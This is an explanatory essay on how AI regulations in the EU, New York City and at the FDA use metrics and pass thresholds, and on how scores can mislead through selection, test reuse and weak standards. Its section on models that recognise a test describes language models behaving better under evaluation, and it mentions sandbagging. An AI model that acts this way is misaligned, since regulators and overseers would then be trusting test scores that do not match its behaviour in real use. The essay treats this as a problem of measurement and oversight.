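The strictest product rules in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Developers must test these systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they defined beforehand, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 9*. The Commission's text of *Article 15* requires an appropriate level of accuracy, and developers must declare both the level and the metric in the instructions for use. Neither article defines an appropriate level.

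Defining the metric beforehand stops a developer from trying many metrics and reporting the most flattering one, but the developer can still choose an easy one. For example, if 2% of patients have a disease, software that reports that no patient has it is 98% accurate.

Official standards are supposed to supply the missing detail, but they are late. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, citing that delay among its reasons. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then don't have to comply until their design changes significantly, which gives developers a reason to put off a redesign even if it would make the system safer. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial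 Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in the Act's robustness and cybersecurity requirements.

The EU's rules for the general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots have applied since 2 August 2025. The most capable of these models are classed as having "systemic risk", meaning they could do large-scale harm. *Article 55* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires their developers to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial tests that try to make the model misbehave. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's market access and fine its developer up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to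 Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), calls for large enough samples, test data kept out of training, and evidence that results carry over to real use. It also calls for independent outside evaluators, but a developer can skip them if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one that counts as safe. One condition is that the new model scores at most negligibly higher than the earlier one on every relevant benchmark.

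This condition gives developers an incentive to seek low scores. A new model is unlikely to meet it by chance. If it is as capable as the old one, it has only about a 3% chance of scoring lower on all five independent benchmarks. But poor prompts or too little computing time would lower every score at once. The Code therefore requires developers to draw out a model's full abilities in the Code's main evaluations, and a regulator should check that they do the same for the benchmarks used to justify an exemption.

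New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since 5 July 2023, covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. According to the law firm summary *NYC Publishes Final Rule for AEDT Law and Identifies New Enforcement Date*, the tool must have had a bias audit no more than a year before an employer uses it, and the employer must publish information about the audit and notify candidates. AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools* notes that the audit must report impact ratios by sex, race and ethnicity. A group's impact ratio, for which the law sets no minimum, is the share of its candidates that the tool selects divided by the share for the group it selects most often.

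Since 2022, US law has also let the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approve changes to a medical device in advance. Under the FDA's guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a maker submits a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one and what results would be good enough. The maker can then release an update that meets the plan without applying again.

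| Rule | Metric | Goal | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk systems | accuracy or another measure the developer chooses | safety and respect for rights in real use | easy measures, and test cases unlike real ones |
| EU, models with systemic risk | results of capability and safety evaluations | low risk of large-scale harm | weak testing, and models that recognise a test |
| New York City | impact ratio | hiring without discrimination | small groups, and no measure of who could do the job |
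| FDA change plans | performance targets for each update | benefit to patients | repeated use of test data, and gradual decline |

A product can gradually get worse if its maker compares each update only with the previous version. If the test allows each update to be up to one percentage point worse, ten updates could lose ten points without any of them failing. Comparing each update with the original version as well prevents this.

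### A test with 500 cases

Suppose a system must answer at least 95% of cases correctly and the test has 500 cases, so it needs at least 475 correct answers to pass. A system whose true rate is 94% will average 470, but the standard deviation is about 5.3, so it passes about one time in five.

Suppose the developer makes ten versions, all with a true rate of 94%, and tests each on a fresh sample of 500 cases. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The highest-scoring version will average about 95.6% on its test, but users will still get 94%.

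Usually some versions really are better than others. If the true rates average 94% and have a standard deviation of one percentage point, luck in the test adds a standard deviation of about 1.06 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1.06²), or 1.46 points. The highest of ten scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, or about 96.2%. The variance of the true rates is 47% of the total, so on average nearly half of the winner's measured gain is real, and its true rate is about 95.1%.

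Choosing the best of ten versions is therefore worthwhile, but the chosen version's score is not evidence that it meets the standard comfortably. Shrinking that score towards the average of all ten, as with the drafts that the editor's readers scored with different accuracy, would give the right estimate on average. A regulator can do this only if the developer discloses how many versions it tested and how they scored.

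### Requiring a margin and a fresh test

A regulator can make it less likely that a system passes by luck by applying the threshold to a confidence bound instead of the score. The system then passes only if one with a true rate of exactly 95% would have at most a 5% chance of scoring as high. With 500 cases, this requires at least 484 correct answers, or 96.8%.

| Test | Correct answers needed | A 94% system passes | At least one of ten 94% systems passes | A 96% system passes |
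|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 cases, no margin | 475 | 20% | 89% | 89% |
| 500 cases, with margin | 484 | 0.3% | 3% | 22% |
| 5,000 cases, with margin | 4,776 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 96% |

With 500 cases, the margin causes a system with a true rate of 96% to fail about four times in five, even though it meets the standard. With 5,000 cases, a score of 95.5% is enough, so the same system would usually pass. This gives developers of good systems a reason to pay for larger tests.

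The calculation treats the cases as independent. If the 500 cases are ten scans from each of 50 patients, mistakes will tend to cluster by patient. With a correlation of 0.3 between mistakes on the same patient's scans, 500 scans give only about as much information as 135 independent ones. A confidence bound also accounts only for chance in which cases were sampled. If the test hospital's patients are easier to diagnose than patients elsewhere, testing more of them won't correct for this.

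The developer should also use one set of cases to choose a version and another to certify it. In the example with ten equally good versions, the highest scorer on the first set then has only a 20% chance of passing an unadjusted test on the second, compared with 89% if the same set is used for both. The score on the second set is also a fair estimate of the chosen version's true rate.

This works only if the final test happens once. A developer who keeps changing the system and retesting it until a version passes is again choosing by luck. Some retries are reasonable, since developers do fix faults, and a regulator can allow for them by raising the pass mark. If the regulator allows ten attempts and wants the total chance of wrongly passing a system below 95% accuracy to stay under 5%, each attempt should have at most a 0.5% chance of wrongly passing it. With 500 cases, the pass mark would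 then be 488 correct answers.

### Using the same cases again

Fresh test cases are expensive, especially if doctors have to label them, so developers often reuse a test. How much harm reuse does depends on what developers learn each time they run the test.

Reusing the same 500 cases is fairly safe if the tester reports only that a version failed. The developer then learns only that it has to try again, so it could have listed all ten versions in advance. The pass mark of 488 therefore still works across all ten attempts, provided that the developer has no other information about the cases.

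Exact scores reveal much more. Suppose each of the 500 cases has a yes or no answer, and someone submits sets of random guesses. About half the sets will score slightly above 50%. The person keeps those, reverses the answers in the others, and takes a majority vote on each case. The combined answers will score about 64% on the test after 100 submissions and about 79% after 500, but on new cases they will still be right half the time.

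Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on machine learning competitions in *The Ladder* (2015). Their remedy is to report a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin, and to repeat the old score otherwise. Most submissions then reveal very little. The possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but it shrinks roughly with the cube root of the number of test cases. For 500 cases and 100 submissions, the formula without its constants gives an error of 28 percentage points, so the guarantee is useful only for much larger tests.

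Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a related method in *The reusable holdout* (2015). A program compares a system's scores on the training data and the reserved test data. If the two are close, it reports only the training score. If they differ, it reports the test score with random noise added. Developers can ask a very large number of questions this way, as long as few of the answers reveal a large difference. In the paper's simulation, the labels were random, so no method could be right more than half the time. Ordinary reuse of the test data made a classifier appear to be right more than 60% of the time, but the new method correctly put it at about 50%.

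These are worst cases, and ordinary developers don't usually attack a test. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new version of ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs researchers had reused for years. Accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points, but the models ranked in almost the same order, and those with the best old scores tended to lose least. That pattern suggests the new photographs were harder, not that researchers had fitted their models to the old ones. Comparisons between models had suffered little from the reuse. But a legal threshold applies to the score itself, so a system that passed at 95% on the old photographs might have failed on the new ones.

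AI developers often select models by score even without a legal threshold. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by visitors' votes, before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the highest-scoring one will appear about two standard errors better than it is.

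### Impact ratios in New York

The impact ratio is very sensitive to luck when groups are small. If a tool selects 60 of 200 men (30%) and 12 of 50 women (24%), the women's impact ratio is 0.80, which just meets a common rule of thumb in US employment law. But the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.47 to 1.37, so the data are compatible with either a serious disadvantage or an advantage for women.

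The formula also makes fair tools look unfair. Suppose a tool selects 30% of each of six groups in the long run, and each group has 50 candidates. By chance, the highest observed rate will average about 38% and the lowest about 22%, so the lowest impact ratio will be roughly 0.57. This is the optimizer's curse again, because the formula divides by the highest observed rate.

An employer with too little historical data can rely on an audit that uses test data. According to Mondaq's *New York City Releases Final Rules Implementing Local Law 144*, the published summary must then give the reason for using test data and describe how it was obtained. Test data can make the estimate more precise, but the invented or borrowed candidates in it may differ from the employer's own.

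An employer can also improve the ratio without helping anyone. If the tool rejects ten more men, the men's rate falls to 25% and the women's ratio rises from 0.80 to 0.96, although no more women get through. A tool that chose candidates at random would have a true ratio of 1. The ratio therefore needs to be paired with measures of whether the tool selects people who can do the job and whether it wrongly rejects capable candidates more often in some groups.

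Few employers have published audits, so there is little evidence on whether the law has made hiring fairer. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. A missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because the law covers only tools that play a large part in a decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. But if employers whose tools have poor ratios are more likely to decide that the law doesn't apply to them, the published ratios will be better than the ratios for all the tools in use.

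The New York State Comptroller's 2025 audit found that enforcement was weak too. The city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. With so little compliance, the law's record can't show whether optimising the impact ratio helps or hurts.

### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

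Developers often cite scores on safety benchmarks as evidence that a model is safe. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues asked whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond general capability. They tested dozens of language models on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning and combined each model's results into one capability score. They calculated how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlated with capability scores across the models.

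Capability correlated very strongly with scores on several safety benchmarks, including those for ethical knowledge and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A correlation of 0.8 would mean differences in capability account for 64% of the variation in the safety score. Other benchmarks, such as those for bias and for telling users what they want to hear, were much less closely related to capability. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, more capable models scored as less safe.

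A safety benchmark can correlate strongly with capability and still be valid, since a more capable model may give fewer false answers. But a developer could then meet a safety threshold just by training a larger model, which might also be better at causing harm in ways the benchmark doesn't measure. A regulator can reduce this problem by comparing each model with others of similar capability, so that only the part of its score that capability doesn't predict counts as progress on safety.

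The models in that study are now old, and correlations can change as training methods change. Later work has tried to design measures that exclude capability from the start. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren and colleagues separated honesty from accuracy. They asked a model what it believed, then pressured it to say something else. They counted a false statement as a lie only if it contradicted the model's belief. Larger models were more accurate but not more honest, so a test that mixed the two would have shown an improvement in honesty that hadn't happened.

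### Models that recognise a test

A language model may be able to tell that it is being tested, for example because a scenario is too neat or the people in it have generic names. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues found that leading models could distinguish test conversations from real ones much better than chance, though not as well as people could. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its report on the model's abilities and risks, reported more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated (Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, 2026).

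A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes the model's behaviour. Anthropic investigated this for its 2025 Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some evaluations, which suggests that some of the original results were too favourable.

A measured violation rate can mislead a regulator when a model recognises that it is being tested. Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those, but breaks a rule 5% of the time otherwise. Its measured violation rate is 20% of 5%, or 1%. The next version recognises 95% of tests and breaks the rule 8% of the time otherwise. Its measured rate falls to 5% of 8%, or 0.4%, even though it behaves worse in real use.

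Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that caused the same kind of error in emissions tests. A developer that trains a model to do well on evaluations could accidentally produce one that behaves well only when it detects signs of a test, since training may reward that behaviour.

The Code of Practice lists a model's ability to recognise an evaluation as a possible source of systemic risk. It requires developers to minimise the risk of deception during testing, including "sandbagging", where a model deliberately performs below its ability. It also suggests documenting how the test environment differs from the real world. Developers can go further by building tests from real user requests and checking a sample of actual use for the same violations. If violations are much more common in real use than in the tests, the test scores are unreliable, whatever the cause. But real use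 contains few examples of rare, catastrophic behaviour, so developers still depend on artificial tests for it.

### Which company has to meet the standard

For many AI products, one company develops a general-purpose model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as medical advice. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a game-theoretic model to show that a weak safety standard that applies only to the second company can make the final product less safe.

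In the simplest version, the developer brings the product to safety level b₀ and the adapter then raises it to b₁. Safer products earn more, so revenue equals b₁. If the companies share it equally, their profits are

developer: b₁/2 − b₀²

adapter: b₁/2 − (b₁ − b₀)².

Each company gets half of the revenue from any safety it adds, and the cost of adding more rises with the amount already added. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, where the cost of adding slightly more equals the extra revenue it would get, so the final safety level is 0.5. The table shows the results under different minimum standards, including two examples from the paper: 0.49 for the adapter alone, and 0.5 for the developer with 1 for the adapter.

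| Minimum for developer | Minimum for adapter | Safety from developer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Adapter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| none | 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| none | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| none | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.414 | 0 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

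When only the adapter has to reach 0.49, the developer can stop investing in safety altogether, because the adapter must still reach the minimum and still makes a small profit. Final safety is then lower than it would have been with no standard. Any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety here, while a lower minimum changes nothing and a higher one raises safety.

A strict minimum of 1 for the adapter alone produces a safe product, but the developer then contributes just enough to keep the adapter in business, and the adapter makes no profit. With minimums for both, safety doubles and each company earns a third more than without regulation. The standards enforce an agreement that the companies couldn't keep by promise alone, because each would save money by doing less once the other had committed.

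Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies get some of the revenue, some weak standard for the adapter backfires, and that regulation can always benefit both companies by slightly raising both their levels. In a numerical example with three adapters, where companies invest in performance as well as safety, a standard for the adapters alone reduced safety in two of the three products and in total. Adding a standard for the developer prevented this.

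The model assumes that everyone can measure safety exactly and that companies always comply. With a noisy test, a standard of 0.5 could in practice be 0.45, which is within the harmful range. A regulator should therefore set a margin large enough to allow for measurement error. The model also assumes that safer products earn more. If customers can't tell how safe a product is, companies may provide little safety without a rule, leaving less for a weak standard to reduce.

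The AI Act puts duties on both kinds of company, though the high-risk rules start more than two years after those for general-purpose models. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, who often buy their tools from suppliers. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the model's result doesn't apply directly. But a city that added a low minimum for employers alone should check whether their suppliers would then do less.

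### Publishing the metric and hiding the questions

A regulator also has to decide how much of a test to publish. People who favour openness point out that outsiders can find mistakes in a test only if they can see it. A wrong answer key or a missing group of users may go unnoticed for years if only the developer and the regulator have access. Companies also need to know what the law requires before they design a product.

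Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, describe how computer security experts came to reject reliance on secrecy. They accept that hiding how a system works can make it harder to attack, but relying on secrecy as the main defence creates false confidence and prevents the outside scrutiny that finds and fixes flaws. They also cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that publishing code helps only if people study it and developers fix the faults promptly.

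The case for secrecy is stronger for test questions than for most software. Once questions and answers are on the internet, they can end up in a model's training data even if nobody intends to cheat. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new school maths problems in the style of a popular public test. Some families of models did noticeably worse on the new problems, although the strongest models did about as well on both. Publishing questions about dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, could also help the people the test is supposed to guard against.

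A developer can see private test questions if the evaluator sends them to a model on the developer's computers. The Code of Practice forbids developers to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside evaluations without the evaluators' permission, but an outsider may find it hard to tell whether they comply. A private test can also be unfair to a company that fails because of an error in the test that it has no way to discover.

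A rule from cryptography suggests how a regulator could combine openness with secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a system for secret messages should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. Only the key has to be secret, and users can change it if it leaks. A regulator could likewise publish the metric, the pass mark, how it selects cases and a set of old questions, and keep only the current questions private. Independent reviewers could check the current questions for mistakes, and the regulator could publish them once it has replaced them.

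Whether test questions need to be secret depends on how easily someone could use them to pass without improving the product. Crash testers can publish their methods in detail because a car has no answers to memorise, but a language model can memorise the answers to 500 questions. The budget for a test like that should include the cost of writing new questions from the start.
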